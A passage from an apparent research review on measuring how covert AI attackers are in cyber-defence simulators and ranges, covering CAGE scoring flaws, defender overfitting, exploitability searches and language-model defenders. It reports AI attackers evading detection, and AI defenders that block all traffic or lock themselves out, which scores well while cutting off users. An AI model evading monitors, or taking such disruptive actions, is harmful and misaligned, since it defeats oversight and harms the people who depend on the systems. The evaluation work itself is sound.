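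The simulator also ignores any order it receives for a defender agent that is busy with an earlier action, but it still deducts points for an ignored Restore. Both reference defenders have a check that makes them wait until the earlier action finishes. When the auditors switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41. The simulator carried out identical actions at every step of all 100 episodes, so the lower score did not reflect any change in what the defender detected or repaired, or in what the attacker achieved.

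Another of the audit's experiments tested more directly whether better detection improves the score. The auditors gave KEEP a scripted supervisor that could read the simulator's true state. Whenever an idle defender agent was responsible for a compromised machine, the supervisor ordered a Restore of that machine, and otherwise KEEP acted as usual. The supervisor changed the average score by −5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −21.3 to +10.1. The additional Restores prevented about 31 points of other losses but incurred about 37 points in charges. Detection therefore hardly affects the score against the attacker that decides the leaderboard. It can matter against other attackers, since a similar supervisor raised the score by hundreds of points against a more destructive attacker that the auditors wrote.

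### The defender's own randomness

KEEP doesn't always take the action it considers best. It draws each action at random according to its probabilities, so two runs on the same network with the same attacker script can go very differently. Rice and colleagues ran each of the 100 episodes with four different sampling seeds. Within an episode, the scores had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between episodes, which reflect how hard each network was, had a standard deviation of 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own sampling is therefore

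59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%.

A few extreme episodes raise this figure, which falls to 72% without the five most extreme. Even so, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The leaderboard's first and second places are 4.65 points apart, a gap that doesn't show which defender is better if their scores vary about as much as KEEP's.

Because KEEP samples its actions, an attacker can look quiet in a covertness test just because the defender drew poor actions. Evaluators therefore have to repeat each run with different sampling seeds as well as different networks. Making KEEP always take its most probable action would remove this randomness, but its score would drop to −552.22, making it a much weaker opponent.

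Retraining also produces a different opponent. The auditors trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its training program, and the results ranged from −316.72 to −189.97. An evaluator who wants comparable results should use the released weights rather than retrain the defender from the published method.

### How often KEEP restores the right machine

Since the total score is such a weak measure of detection, one could instead look at recovery precision, the share of KEEP's Restores that hit a compromised machine. Rice and colleagues counted a Restore as correct if the attacker was on the machine just before the Restore finished, and KEEP's precision was 45.6%. The attacker held 18.9% of the defended machines on average, so KEEP did much better than random. Its Remove actions were correct only 24.1% of the time, which is not much better than random. Removes carry no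 direct penalty, so training did less to discourage incorrect ones.

The auditors then counted a Restore as correct if the defender had received any alert about the machine since last cleaning it. By this standard, 71.6% of the same Restores were correct. A 2026 paper on a rival defender, ACDZero, gives a figure of 61% for KEEP but does not define "correct". The machine's true state is the right standard for choosing an opponent, because the alert-based standard gives a defender credit for acting on a false alert.

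H-MARL Expert's precision is about 75% according to its developers' scoring program, which counts Restores and Removes together. KEEP's is 33% when the auditors combine the two kinds of action. Nobody has run the same scoring program on both defenders, but the gap is large enough that H-MARL Expert probably picks its targets more accurately. Precision doesn't account for compromised machines that a defender never touches, so it can't be used as a measure of sensitivity.

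The quality of the alerts limits how well any defender can do. Rice and colleagues tested a simple memory that keeps each machine flagged from its first alert until the defender cleans it. Against the standard attacker, 38% of machines were flagged at any given time, and 28.5% of the flagged machines were compromised. The flags covered 52% of the compromised machines, which implies that they also covered about 34% of the clean ones. That is not much better than flagging machines at random. KEEP's Restores show that a policy can do better by combining the alerts with other information. But when an attacker survives for a long time in CAGE 4, poor telemetry may be the main reason.

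### Faults in CAGE 2

Sometimes the telemetry is missing because of a bug. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) reviewed the CAGE 2 simulator and published a repaired version. They found that the defender's observations sometimes failed to show that the attacker had exploited a machine, which made the detection rate much lower on certain hosts. An attacker whose route happened to pass through those hosts would have looked covert, and rerunning the test would have given the same wrong result.

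Other faults affected the defender's actions and its reward. The simulator treated one type of decoy as another, and defenders could not remove a third type. The penalty for exploited machines worked reliably only for some types of exploit, so a policy trained in this simulator could have learned to ignore an attack because it carried no penalty. The published CAGE 2 scores come from the original simulator, so a defender that did well there may have adapted to its bugs.

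### Choosing an opponent

A CAGE 4 score combines how well a defender detects attackers, how well it repairs machines, how much it disrupts users, and how many Restores it orders. It is a reasonable measure of how well a defender runs a simulated military base, if one accepts the organisers' penalties. But it does not rank defenders by how well they notice intruders, so the winner could be a poor detector with good firewall rules.

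An evaluator can instead measure detection directly, because the simulator tracks which machines the attacker holds at every turn. The evaluator can record how long the defender took to analyse or clean each compromised machine, if it ever did, and how often it did the same to uncompromised machines. These figures would give a rough sensitivity and false-alarm rate for KEEP, H-MARL Expert or a simple rule, and the simple rule might be the best opponent. The official evaluation program doesn't save the true state, but Rice and colleagues have released a tool that does.

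The best argument for these gyms is that anyone can make such measurements in them. CybORG keeps what the attacker did and when in memory, whereas in a real network, and even in many realistic ranges, people have to reconstruct it afterwards.

The gyms also take little computing power to run. TTCP required every CAGE 4 entry to complete 100 episodes within three hours on a modest rented computer. MiniCAGE, a simplified version of CAGE 2 by Emerson and colleagues, runs up to about 1,000 times faster than the original when playing many games in parallel. The audit lists 123 combinations of defender, attacker and settings, each with 100 episodes, whereas AISI ran each model only 12 times on the far more expensive Zero Energy. If an attacker's true stealth score is 50%, an estimate from 12 runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 runs.

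The results are also repeatable once the evaluation program is fixed to seed the defender's random choices as well as the network. With that change, the auditors got the same result from a short test on two different machines, to the last printed digit. This makes it possible to change one thing, such as H-MARL Expert's check, and see exactly what difference it makes.

### Placing a language-model attacker in CAGE 4

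*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) put language models on the defending side of CAGE 4, alongside trained agents. To test a language model as the attacker instead, an evaluator would need a program that turns the simulator's output into text and the model's answers into permitted actions. CAGE 4 allows one attacker agent in each zone, so the evaluator would also have to decide whether one model controls them all.

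The program must make the model wait while an action is in progress, because the simulator silently discards any orders an attacker issues during that time, as it does with defenders. An exploit takes four turns, so a model that issued an order every turn would lose three of every four orders during its exploits and look less capable than it is. Rice and colleagues note that a red-team study from September 2026 used attackers that act every turn, without reporting whether they have such a check.

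Some rules would also have to change. The simulated users' phishing mistakes can give the attacker a new foothold without any action on its part, so the evaluator should turn these mistakes off or count the affected runs separately. The stealth score S also needs a goal that the attacker reaches at a definite time, but CAGE 4 only adds up penalties over 500 turns. That goal could be the first Impact on a server in an operational zone.

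Deciding what counts as a detection event is harder because KEEP acts without ever raising an alarm. It orders so many Restores that even randomly chosen ones would hit a compromised machine in almost every run. Evaluators can check for lucky hits as they would with alarms, by comparing KEEP's Restores from one run with the attacker's positions in another. They should also run KEEP with no attacker, although it might behave oddly because it always had an opponent in training.

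With all this in place, the test could show whether a model plans well under the threat of detection, for example whether it accepts a slower scan when it has time to spare. It could not show whether the model is fast enough to outpace a defender, because the rules fix how long each action takes, regardless of how quickly the model chooses it. It also could not show whether the model can make its activity hard to notice, because the simulator's parameters determine how noticeable that activity is. Measuring this skill requires a range in which the attacker types real commands and the machines write real logs. KEEP can't currently read such logs or act on real machines, and King and colleagues acknowledge that turning its simple actions into real security measures would take further engineering.

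## Testing whether a trained defender has overfitted

KEEP and H-MARL Expert learned to defend a network against a scripted attacker, and a language model under test will not follow that script. A defender has overfitted if it does well against the attackers it trained on and badly against others. A stealth score obtained with an overfitted defender partly measures how unfamiliar the attacker is to that defender. Published scores don't show whether a defender has overfitted, because the CAGE organisers score defenders against the same attackers that entrants train on.

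### Two policies for two scripts

The winner of the first CAGE challenge shows how overfitting can arise. According to *Beyond CAGE*, its developers trained one policy against B-line, another against Meander, and a third solely to choose between them. The design suits the contest because B-line heads straight for the operational server, while Meander works through each subnet. Once the third policy has recognised the scripted attacker, the policy trained against that attacker can do whatever worked best in training.

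The third policy can only choose between two specialists, though. If the attacker follows neither script, the policy still has to pick one, and that specialist may respond to an attack that isn't happening. Suppose B-line always reaches a certain server on turn 8. A specialist could learn to clean that server on turn 9, whatever the alerts show. It would stop B-line without detecting it, and would be useless against an attacker that arrives on turn 12.

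There is some evidence that trained defenders anticipate in this way. *Beyond CAGE* describes six defenders that Apple researchers entered in CAGE 2, and another they trained for comparison that could see the attacker's true state, with no false or missing alerts. In 100-turn games against B-line, the comparison defender lost 14.9 points, while the best entry lost only 11.5 with the ordinary alerts. The paper attributes this to B-line's fixed route, which is easy to anticipate, so seeing the true state adds little. The comparison defender also used mostly default training settings, so the best entry's better tuning may explain part of the gap.

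*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024) describes a similar design in the winner of CAGE 2, which used hand-written rules to choose between its two policies. Some researchers still use a single scripted attacker. For example, the CAGE 2 experiments in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) use only B-line. That may be enough to compare ways of rewarding a defender, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting defenders against other attackers.

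A test can differ from training in the attacker's behavior, the network's layout, or the defender's observations. Evaluators should check each kind of change separately, since a defender may handle one and fail on another.

### New attacker behaviour

The Apple researchers tested their six entries against RandomMeander, an attacker that none of the entries had trained on. It works like Meander, but it can attack the same machine more than once. This wastes turns but lets the attacker retake machines that the defender has cleaned. The table gives the average points lost in 100-turn games.

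| Defender | B-line | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (never acts) | 1,134 | 972 | 794 |
| Simple restore rule | 184 | 193 | 175 |
| Best ensemble of trained policies | 11.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Single tuned policy | 17.0 | 22.8 | 37.5 |
| Hierarchical policy | 17.7 | 57.9 | 42.1 |

RandomMeander is the weakest of the three attackers against an undefended network, and the simple rule also does slightly better against it than against Meander. Yet five of the six trained defenders, all except the hierarchical policy, lost between 11% and 65% more points to it than to Meander. This is fairly convincing evidence of overfitting, because a harder attack would have hurt the rule as well. But the overfitting was mild, since the largest increase was about 15 points and every trained defender still did far better than the rule.

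Rice and colleagues found a much larger fall in defenders' scores in CAGE 4. They wrote an impact-focused attacker that can take the same actions as the standard one but uses them at different frequencies. When the standard attacker controls a machine and still has more of the network to discover, it uses half its moves there on discovery and half on causing damage, while the impact-focused attacker uses 95% on damage. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76, about six times the original loss in each case.

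These losses are in reward and don't show that the defenders detected less. The attacker more often chooses actions that lose the defenders points, so a defender that noticed as much as before would still score worse. The auditors' alert data suggest that detection changed little. In runs where a scripted supervisor helped KEEP, the attacker held about 20% of the defended machines under the impact-focused script and 21% under the standard one. A simple memory of past alerts covered 48% of the compromised machines under the impact-focused script and 52% under the standard one.

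The different frequencies also explain only part of the fall, about 129 of the 928 points on their own. The impact-focused attacker also prefers to return to machines it already controls. When the auditors removed this preference but kept the new frequencies, KEEP scored −316.62. The rest of the fall appears only when the attacker keeps returning to the same machines.

The evidence does not justify attributing the entire 928-point loss to overfitting. If overfitting caused all of it, further training against the new, impact-focused attacker should recover most of it. The auditors continued KEEP's training against that attacker three times, and the three versions gained only about 26, 72 and 109 points on average. A supervisor that could see the network's true state recovered 67% of the loss, so much of the damage was preventable. KEEP may have needed longer training, or the alerts may have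 been too poor for it to learn from.

Unfamiliar attackers can also be easier to defend against. The auditors ran KEEP against eight other scripts it had not trained on. KEEP lost fewer points to seven of them than to the standard attacker, scoring between −99 and −166. Against the eighth it scored −206, which is worse than its score against the standard attacker by barely more than the noise. An evaluator who tried only one new attacker could have reached very different conclusions about KEEP's robustness, depending on which one they chose.

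### New network layouts

*Beyond CAGE* also reports tests on three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. One changes only the layout, giving the attacker more routes from the user machines to the enterprise servers. Four of the six defenders lost 25% to 43% more points there than on the original network, and the other two scored about the same. The extra losses came from games against B-line, whose route had become less predictable. Meander compromises all the user machines anyway, so the extra routes make no difference to it.

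Many defenders can't run on a network of a different size because their input is a list of fixed length. Nyberg and Johnson avoided this with a message-passing neural network, which represents the machines as a graph, much as KEEP does. They trained it on a version of the CAGE 2 network with 13 hosts by their count, then tested it without retraining on seven versions with 10 to 16 hosts. They also trained a conventional defender specifically for each of the seven.

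The measure was the share of games in which the defender lost no points. The best graph defender by this measure averaged 31% across all seven networks, against 39% for the specialists and zero for an untrained policy. Results varied widely between networks. On the 16-host network, the graph defender scored 10% and the specialist 49%, but on the 11-host network the graph defender scored 34% and the specialist zero. The graph defender's total loss was also about twice the specialists', at 150 points against 78.

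This is reasonable evidence that a defender can carry some of its skill to a new layout, with some loss of performance. It is less informative about the effect of layout alone, because Nyberg and Johnson trained only against Meander but tested against both Meander and B-line. The shares and totals above combine the two attackers, so they don't show how much of any shortfall comes from the unfamiliar B-line. Nyberg and Johnson also chart average rewards against Meander alone, which are a better guide to the effect of layout.

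The only direct evidence of overfitting in CAGE 4 is weak. KEEP's released training program reuses a single random network layout. Rice and colleagues compared this with training on new layouts throughout, using one training seed. The single-layout version scored higher at the first four checkpoints but finished 70 points lower. Retraining KEEP with a different seed can change its score by more than that, so the gap may not be due to the layouts.

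### New observations

The largest drops in performance in *Beyond CAGE* came from changing what the defender saw. In CAGE 2, the defender's observation is a list of 52 bits, with four bits for each machine in a fixed order. In one altered network, the researchers swapped two enterprise servers, together with their operating systems, and left the attack route unchanged. All six defenders lost between 89% and 213% more points than on the original network. The simple restore rule stayed within a few percent of its original score.

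The defenders had learned facts about particular positions in the list. A decoy works only on certain operating systems, and the observation doesn't include a machine's operating system, so the defender has to remember which decoy suits which position. Nyberg and Johnson make the more general point that a machine's position implicitly identifies it. After the swap, the defenders probably kept deploying decoys that no longer suited the machines.

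A third altered network had four user machines swapped and a different attack route. Losses there rose by 30% to 191%, but because both changes were made at once, it's unclear how much each contributed. The two ensembles, the best defenders on the original network, were the worst affected in both swaps. A high score under familiar conditions may therefore be a slight warning sign of overfitting.

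Evaluators can easily test whether a defender has overfitted. They can shuffle the order of the machines in the simulator, leave everything else the same, and rerun the defender. A defender that responds to evidence should score about the same. Evaluators can also replace the alerts with a recording from an unrelated run. If the defender does just as well, it was following a fixed schedule instead of responding to the alerts.

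### How an unfamiliar attacker gets a high stealth score

Cross-play means running every attacker against every defender and comparing all the results. The table below gives invented stealth scores (S), as percentages, for four attackers and four defenders. The defenders only watch, and their thresholds are set so that each raises the same number of false alarms a day. Each attacker reaches its goal in 90% of runs.

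| Attacker (invented) | D1, trained on Scripts 1 and 2 | D2, trained on other scripts | D3, fixed rules | D4, trained on many attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script 1 | 5 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Script 2 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Newcomer | 70 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet | 60 | 55 | 65 | 50 |

An evaluator who used only D1 would report that Newcomer is the most covert of the four systems. Yet each of the other defenders catches Newcomer more easily than it catches the other three systems. Newcomer's activity is visible in the telemetry, but D1 misses it because it resembles nothing in D1's training. Quiet scores slightly lower against D1, but its scores stay high against all four defenders, which is much better evidence of covertness.

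D1 does not look weak on average. The mean S in its column is 36%, compared with 31%, 40% and 29% for the others. A single figure for each defender's strength is useful for other purposes, but it would not show the fault.

The fixed rules make it possible to put a number on the overfitting. Leaving out the benign activity, which is the same throughout, let S(new, d) be the score of an unfamiliar attacker against the trained defender d, and S(old, d) the average score of the attackers in its training. Let r be a reference defender that trained on none of them. Then

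overfitting gap = [S(new, d) − S(old, d)] − [S(new, r) − S(old, r)].

Subtracting the second bracket removes the part of the change that occurs because the new attacker is easier or harder to notice in general. With D3 as the reference and Newcomer as the new attacker, the gap for D1 is (70 − 7.5) − (20 − 37.5), or 80 percentage points. With Quiet as the new attacker, it is (60 − 7.5) − (65 − 37.5), or 25 points. The gap depends on the reference, so evaluators should try more than one reference.

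### Held-out attackers and cross-play

To test for overfitting, whoever trains the defender sets some attackers aside before training and doesn't use them to train the defender or to choose between versions of it. These held-out attackers should behave differently from the training attackers, so running the same script with a new random seed is not enough.

Labels are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) trained three types of defender against "baseline", "stealthy" and "aggressive" attackers in CyberWheel, another network-defence simulator. They counted the steps the attacker took before its first damaging action and reported the number exceeded in 95% of runs. One defender did best against the baseline attacker, at 15 steps compared with 11 for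 the other two. Another did best against the stealthy and aggressive attackers, at 18 and 15 steps respectively.

The attacker followed the same script in every case, so this comparison is not cross-play and can't show whether any defender is best against every attacker. Only the rewards used to train the defenders changed, as Mukherjee and colleagues state and their counts of the attacker's actions confirm. The differences therefore come from the training rewards and from chance. Chance could matter a good deal, since each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks among 50 runs. Evaluators who want to know whether two attackers really differ should compare logs of their actions.

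The defenders in a cross-play table also need to differ from each other. If they all trained on the same two scripts, they may all miss the same attacker, and the table won't reveal that shared weakness. Using different training methods helps somewhat. The best three CAGE 2 defenders in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* had learned very different strategies, and even defenders trained with the same type of algorithm did not always learn the same one. But the paper compared strategies by how often the defenders chose each action, and defenders that differ in this way can still miss the same attacker. At least one defender in the table should have learned nothing from the scripts, such as one that follows fixed rules.

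Twenty runs in each cell would be enough to show that D1 has overfitted. A score of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and a score of 15% about 8, so the difference between D1 and D2 on Newcomer is much larger than the noise. Twenty runs would be too few to distinguish a 20% score from a 10% one. For trained defenders that sample their actions at random, the noise can be larger than evaluators expect. Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP policy six times against the impact-focused attacker, on the same 100 networks, and the average scores differed by up to 89 points.

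When the defenders only watch, evaluators can record each attack once and show the same telemetry to every defender. This saves a lot of money if the attacker is an expensive model. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, recording 20 runs would cost about $3,400, while 20 separate runs against each of four defenders would cost about $13,400. Replaying recordings does not work for defenders that respond, because their responses change what the attacker does next.

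An attacker may look covert to every defender in the table only because it is new to all of them. Evaluators can check this after the scored runs by training a copy of one defender on recordings of the attacker, then testing the copy on fresh runs at the same false-alarm rate. If S drops sharply, the telemetry already contained the evidence. If S stays high, the attacker may really be hard to notice, although the training may also have failed, as KEEP's continued training shows. The retrained copy's score should not replace the original one, because it concerns how long the attacker's advantage would last once defenders had seen it.

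### An attacker trained against the frozen defender

Held-out attackers test only the weaknesses somebody thought of. A stronger test is to freeze the defender, so that it no longer learns, and train an attacker specifically to beat it. Ideally, this produces a best response, the attacker that does better than any other against that defender.

Exploitability measures how much a best response gains from the defender's faults. In terms of the stealth score, it is

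E(d) = max S(a, d) − v,

where the maximum is over all permitted attackers a, and v is the score that the best attacker would get against an ideal defender on the same network. Nobody knows v for a realistic network. But v is the same for every defender there, so evaluators can compare defenders by the first term alone. They can't calculate that term exactly either. Any attacker they train gives a lower bound on it, since a better attacker might exist.

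The bound can be very loose. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of search against four frozen CAGE 4 defenders. In one, an attacker learned by PPO, the method used to train the defenders. In the other, a small language model learned to write attack strategies from the results of earlier ones. The table gives the average number of points each defender lost.

| Frozen defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Language-model search |
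|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | 202 | 311 | 2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | 133 | 272 | 850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | 941 | 315 | 2,242 |
| Multi-agent PPO defender | 171 | 262 | 1,717 |

The PPO attackers increased the defenders' losses by only 36% on average, and one did less harm than the standard script. The language-model search increased the losses by 628% on average. An evaluator who had tried only PPO might have called these defenders robust. In CyberWheel, the PPO attacker did slightly better than the search, cutting the defender's reward from about 4,575 to −66, while the search cut it to 36. One failed search is therefore weak evidence of a good defender, so it is worth trying several kinds.

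A search should also find a stronger attacker than a person can write by hand. Against H-MARL Expert, it did not clearly do so. That defender lost 843 points to the impact-focused attacker, which the auditors wrote by hand, and 850 to the attacker that Masukawa and colleagues found by search. The search did much better against KEEP, which lost 2,084 points to the attacker it found and 1,116 to a handwritten one, though the two results come from different trained weights.

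All these figures again measure lost reward. An attacker can learn to cause serious damage in full view of the defender, so the 628% figure doesn't directly measure covertness. To bound exploitability for a stealth test, evaluators would have to train the attacker with a reward for reaching its goal before being detected. They should also read the winning attacker's logs, because it may have found a bug in the simulator instead of a fault in the defender.

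High exploitability does not by itself invalidate a stealth score, because the attacker under test has usually had no practice against that defender and may never find the fault. It is more worrying when the defender is public. Anyone can download KEEP, so a developer could train a model against it, either deliberately or by including CAGE 4 among many training environments. The model could then get a high stealth score because of that training. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping at least one defender private.

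### Training against a population

The usual remedy for overfitting is to train the defender against a growing population of attackers. The double oracle method does this for both sides at once. It starts with a few attackers and a few defenders and records how each attacker scores against each defender in a cross-play table. From this table, it calculates a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders such that neither side can do better by changing its own mixture. It then finds a best response to each mixture, adds the new attacker and defender to the table, and repeats until neither side can improve.

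Suppose the population contains only D1, D2, Script 1 and Newcomer from the invented table. If evaluators use D1 in a share p of runs and D2 in the rest, Script 1 scores 5p + 30(1 − p) percent and Newcomer scores 70p + 15(1 − p) percent. The two scores are equal when p is about 19%, and both are then about 25%. This mix is better for the defence than always using D1, against which Newcomer scores 70%, or always using D2, against which Script 1 scores 30%. In this game v is therefore about 25%, so D1 has an exploitability of about 45 points and D2 of about 5.

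Quiet would score about 56% against the same mixture, so the method would add it to the population as the next attacker. The next defender would train against a mixture that might include Quiet. A defender trained this way can't rely on recognising one or two scripts, because in each round the method searches for an attacker that earlier defenders handled badly.

Nobody can calculate exact best responses in large games, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) approximate them by reinforcement learning. *CyGym* (2025) applies PSRO to a simulated network, where a player may act on any subset of the devices at each step. With only 20 devices, that gives more than a million choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with so many actions, so *CyGym* replaces it with a search that builds up a combined action piece by piece, guided by a learned estimate of its value.

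The amount of computation is another obstacle. Starting from two policies per side, ten rounds would require 20 training runs and a table of 144 cells. Filling the cells takes little computation in a simulator like CybORG, but the training runs take much more, and each can go wrong. Three retrainings of KEEP can finish 127 points apart, so a round may produce no improvement only because of an unlucky seed. The method would then stop early and make the defender look less exploitable than it is. *Beyond CAGE* notes that an earlier attempt at network defence with self-play and pools of opponents had trouble converging on a good policy.

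A training population also includes only attackers that the simulator can represent. In CAGE 4, they would all choose from the same short list of actions, each with a fixed chance of raising an alert. A defender could become nearly unexploitable in that game and still miss a language model that types real commands on a real machine. A defender trained against a population therefore still needs to be tested against held-out attackers that were not part of it.

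## Using a language model as the defender

Unlike KEEP, a language model can defend a range in which the attacker types real commands on real machines, because it can read ordinary log entries and type its own commands. It needs no training on scripted attackers such as B-line and Meander, so it can't overfit to them. But it may act differently on every run, and it can do nearly anything an administrator can, including shutting down the whole network.

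### How such a defender works

A program called a scaffold connects the model to the range. It gives the model its instructions, runs each command the model outputs, and returns the result so the model can choose the next command. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example. On the larger networks, the defender has its own machine, a description of the network, administrator passwords, and access to the system that collects logs from the other machines, while the attacker gets only an entry point.

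In each cycle, the defender reads the latest logs and network traffic for signs of intrusion, such as failed logins, scans and unauthorised programs. When it finds any, the model chooses whether to add a firewall rule, stop a program, change a password, cut a machine off from the network, or set up a decoy.

The defender also starts 30 minutes before the attacker on these networks. It spends much of that time on ordinary security maintenance, such as changing passwords and tightening firewalls. This can lower S by stopping an intruder that the defender never detects.

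A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In sessions of more than eight hours, the scaffold had to summarise the older part of the conversation, and the summaries left out passwords and scan results, so agents repeated work. A defender on the same scaffold could lose an early clue before a later one showed why it mattered, which would favour slow attackers. The researchers had their agents save important findings to files, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

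The defender's instructions also matter. Balassone and colleagues told their defenders that an attacker would soon try to compromise the network, a warning that a company's analysts don't get. A model that expects an attack will probably be quicker to treat ambiguous evidence as hostile, which has the same effect as lowering an alarm threshold.

### Three placements, and servers nobody could reach

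Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first tested their defenders on two networks from MHBench, an open-source cyber range platform. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had 60 minutes to collect flags. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, the company that employs most of the researchers.

| Placement of the defender | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
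|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine achieved little, because the attacker went around it. The small network had a second web server with the same weakness as the guarded one. On the large network, the researchers tried the defender in three positions, one of them on a database that the attacker never reached. In that case the attacker took 20 flags, as many as without a defender, yet the researchers list the defence as 33% successful. They credit the defender with ten flags that the attacker also failed to take without one.

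On the 30-machine network, the zeros are less impressive than they look, because the defenders achieved them by setting the firewalls to reject traffic by default. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say this made every server unreachable, which would shut out customers as well as attackers. The researchers measured the number of flags, the time to the first flag, and the defender's cost. Disconnecting the network would also have produced a zero, because none of these measures gets worse when the web servers stop serving anybody.

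On the six-machine network, the defenders also set restrictive firewall rules and the attacker found no way in, but the paper doesn't establish whether the services still worked for legitimate users.

A shutdown like this makes a stealth score misleading, because S is zero whenever the attacker can't reach its goal. A reader might conclude that the attacker was easy to notice, when the defenders may have closed the network without noticing anything. CAGE 4 discourages shutdowns by deducting points whenever a simulated user fails to reach a service. Evaluators on a realistic range can similarly run scripted users throughout the trial and record how many of their requests succeed. If most requests fail, the run is weak evidence about covertness.

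Telling the defender to be careful does not always prevent mistakes. Balassone and colleagues instructed their defenders to keep every system available and to test changes step by step, but one defender locked itself out of its own machine for the rest of the run. Another left a readable password on the workstations it was protecting, and the attacker found it.

### Less damage without detection

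Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved to two larger ranges supplied by the training company CYBER RANGES. One has about 20 machines and imitates a technology company's enterprise network. The other imitates a military exercise and has about 15, divided between a hospital and a government agency.

On the enterprise network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 machines in about four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over six and needed 12 hours. With alias2-mini defending, it again took over 11, in under five hours. The paper's summary reports that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55%, where 55% is six machines out of 11. This range omits the alias2-mini run, which showed no reduction in the number of machines taken over, and the small network where the attacker still took four of six flags.

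On the military network, the attacker took over no machines against either defender, compared with 16 when there was no defender. But taking over all 16 took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended runs lasted roughly seven and five hours. For the shorter defended run, the fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took over three machines in about four hours.

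In that shorter run, alias2-mini never detected the attacker. It monitored the internal network while the attack took place at the outer edge, and it set firewall rules only on its own machine, which left the others unprotected. The researchers credit the containment mainly to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were part of the network before the defender was added. But with no defender present, the attacker took over three machines in its first session, presumably against the same obstacles, so they may not fully explain the difference. With so few runs, it could also be chance.

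The attacker was also noisy. The researchers had told it to be stealthy, but it scanned widely and guessed passwords in bulk, setting off thousands of alerts. They acknowledge that their results therefore probably overestimate how well the defenders detect attacks. A defender that needs half an hour to notice thousands of failed logins might take far longer to notice a careful intruder, or miss it completely.

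### Five personas against two defenders

In a June 2026 study, Balassone and colleagues used the same two ranges and attacker model to test whether an AI attacker could imitate known hacking groups closely enough to mislead investigators. They gave Opus 4.6 five personas, each based on public descriptions of a real group, and ran each persona once against each defender model on each range, for 20 runs in total.

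The table gives the results on the enterprise network. The times are approximate and start at the attacker's first action.

| Attacker's persona | Opus 4.6 detects after | Machines lost | alias2-mini detects after | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 6 | 8 min | 12 |
| APT29 | 2 h 1 min | 3 | 35 min | 6 |
| APT41 | 21 min | 4 | never | 11 |
| APT44 | 49 min | 2 | 2 h | 10 |
| Lazarus | never | 8 | never | 10 |

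The APT41 persona shows the problem with relying on one defender. Of the five personas, Opus 4.6 caught APT41 soonest, while alias2-mini never caught it. APT41 would therefore rank as the least covert persona in a test that used only Opus 4.6, but would tie with Lazarus as the most covert if the only defender were alias2-mini.

Each combination was run only once, so we can't tell how much of this reversal is due to chance. The earlier study helps a little by adding one run of each defender on the same network. In that run, Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker and alias2-mini took about 20 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that the smaller model was ten times faster. Over six runs each, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 21, 30, 49, about 120 and 121 minutes and missed it once, while alias2-mini detected it after 8, 20, 35 and 120 minutes and missed it twice.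 These results don't show that either defender is reliably faster.

The 20-minute detection is doubtful in any case. The same paper reports that alias2-mini flagged suspicious connections within 54 seconds and blocked them. According to the paper's list of defensive actions, that block stopped connections from the range's own monitoring software. If so, the alarm may have been about benign activity, and it would not count as a detection event under a strict matching rule.

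The APT29 persona's instructions called for extreme stealth, and the APT28 persona's called for fast, aggressive operations. Both defenders took about four times as long to notice APT29 as APT28. The instructions might have had some effect, but two single-run comparisons could easily agree by chance. According to Balassone and colleagues, the attacker used no traditional evasion techniques in any of the 20 runs, although several of the real groups are known for them.

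On the military network, Opus 4.6 detected all five personas, after 10 to 90 minutes. The smaller model detected only one, after 16 minutes. In one run, it missed more than 80,000 password guesses by a single persona. Opus 4.6 detected the same persona on the same network in 23 minutes, from high-severity alerts. The smaller model's run is probably the one missing from the paper's count of undetected attacks.

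Most detections on both networks began with an alert about scanning or failed logins, the kind that ordinary rule-based software produces. The language model often contributed by reading an alert that a rule had already raised and deciding what to do about it. A stealth score against a language model therefore also depends on those rules, and evaluators should hold them fixed as carefully as the model.

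### What limited the damage

Early detection did not protect the enterprise network. The attacker took over the most machines in the run where the defender detected it in 8 minutes, and only three in a run where detection took two hours. Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to how the builders had divided the network and whether the defender replaced existing passwords before the attack began.

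There is fairly good evidence that the passwords mattered. The attackers repeatedly used the security tools' unchanged default passwords. The smaller model mostly left these in place and lost an average of 9.8 machines per enterprise run, compared with 4.6 for Opus 4.6. In the two runs with the fewest losses, Opus 4.6 had replaced the central directory's passwords during its head start.

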